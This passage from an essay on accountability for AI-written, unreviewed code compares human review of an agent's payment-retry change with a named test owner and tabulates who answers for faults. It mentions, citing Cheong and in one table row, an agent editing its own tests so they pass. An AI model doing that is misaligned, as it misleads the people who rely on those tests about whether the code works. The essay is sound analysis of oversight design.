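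Martin's practice kept changing. In August he wrote that he barely looked at the code, but he advised people to read an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, especially the part about what it had not done. By October he had "walked back on his harness use", according to *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026). A harness is the set of tools and constraints around an agent, so this does not mean he had gone back to reading every line.

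At the start of his reply to Martin, Seemann says he first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then recalled that reading had never caught every fault either. He concedes that development without human readers would only have to be better than development with them, and he sees no inherent barrier to that. He does not claim that anyone has achieved it, and Martin's confidence in his results does not measure how many faults got through.

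Even with fewer faults, it would still be unclear who answers for those that remain. Seemann predicts that if a programmer told a judge that the AI wrote the bug, the judge would reply that the programmer signed off on the release. This is not a legal rule, and if the signature were only a formality, holding the programmer responsible would raise the same problem as holding the reviewer responsible. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses a harder case at the software company StrongDM, where no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the replica of the outside service used in the test. People had designed only the system that did this work.

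When tests are wrong, the best person to hold accountable is whoever had the authority to decide they were sufficient and the means to improve them. Cheong and colleagues suggest a named human owner for test files, partly because an agent that can edit its own tests can make them pass. Owning the tests is more manageable than reviewing every change, since one realistic test can protect hundreds of later changes. The owner can still miss a case, and if the company gives her no time to study the payment service, she is accountable for tests she can't properly assess, just as the reviewer was for code changes.

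### The payment change under two arrangements

Suppose the shop adopts Kang's scheme and lists payments as a Tier 1 function. The agent stops after proposing to resend any request that goes unanswered for ten seconds. A payments engineer with 20 minutes reads the proposal and asks what happens if the company has already charged the customer. The agent labels repeated requests, and she reads the finished code before approving its deployment. If she doesn't know enough to judge it, she can record this without penalty, and her manager has to decide what to do.

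Now suppose nobody reads the change, but a named owner of the payment system has spent two days building a better stand-in for the payment company, one that sometimes charges a customer and answers late. The agent's first version of the code fails the test because the stand-in records two charges, so the agent has to correct it. The owner has also set up an hourly check that compares charges with orders. If the test misses the fault, the shop can switch off the new code within about an hour of the first double payment, rather than finding out at the end of the afternoon.

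Both arrangements need someone who knows that a payment can succeed without a reply. The engineer has to remember this whenever a relevant change arrives, whereas the owner has to think of it once and keep the stand-in up to date. If customers pay twice anyway, the shop refunds them in either case. Who else should answer depends on what went wrong:

| Why the fault got through | The engineer reviews the change | The owner relies on tests |
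|---|---|---|
| Someone overlooked the danger of a late answer | The engineer, if she had enough time and knowledge | The owner, if she had enough time to build the test |
| She asked for more time or a specialist and her manager refused | The manager | The manager |
| Someone had sorted the change into too low a tier | Whoever maintains the list of Tier 1 functions | Does not arise |
| The agent altered the test so that it passed | Whoever let the agent edit the test, and the engineer if the edit was visible to her | The owner, if she could have blocked such edits |
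| The payment company behaved in a way nobody could have foreseen | Nobody at the shop is to blame | Nobody at the shop is to blame |
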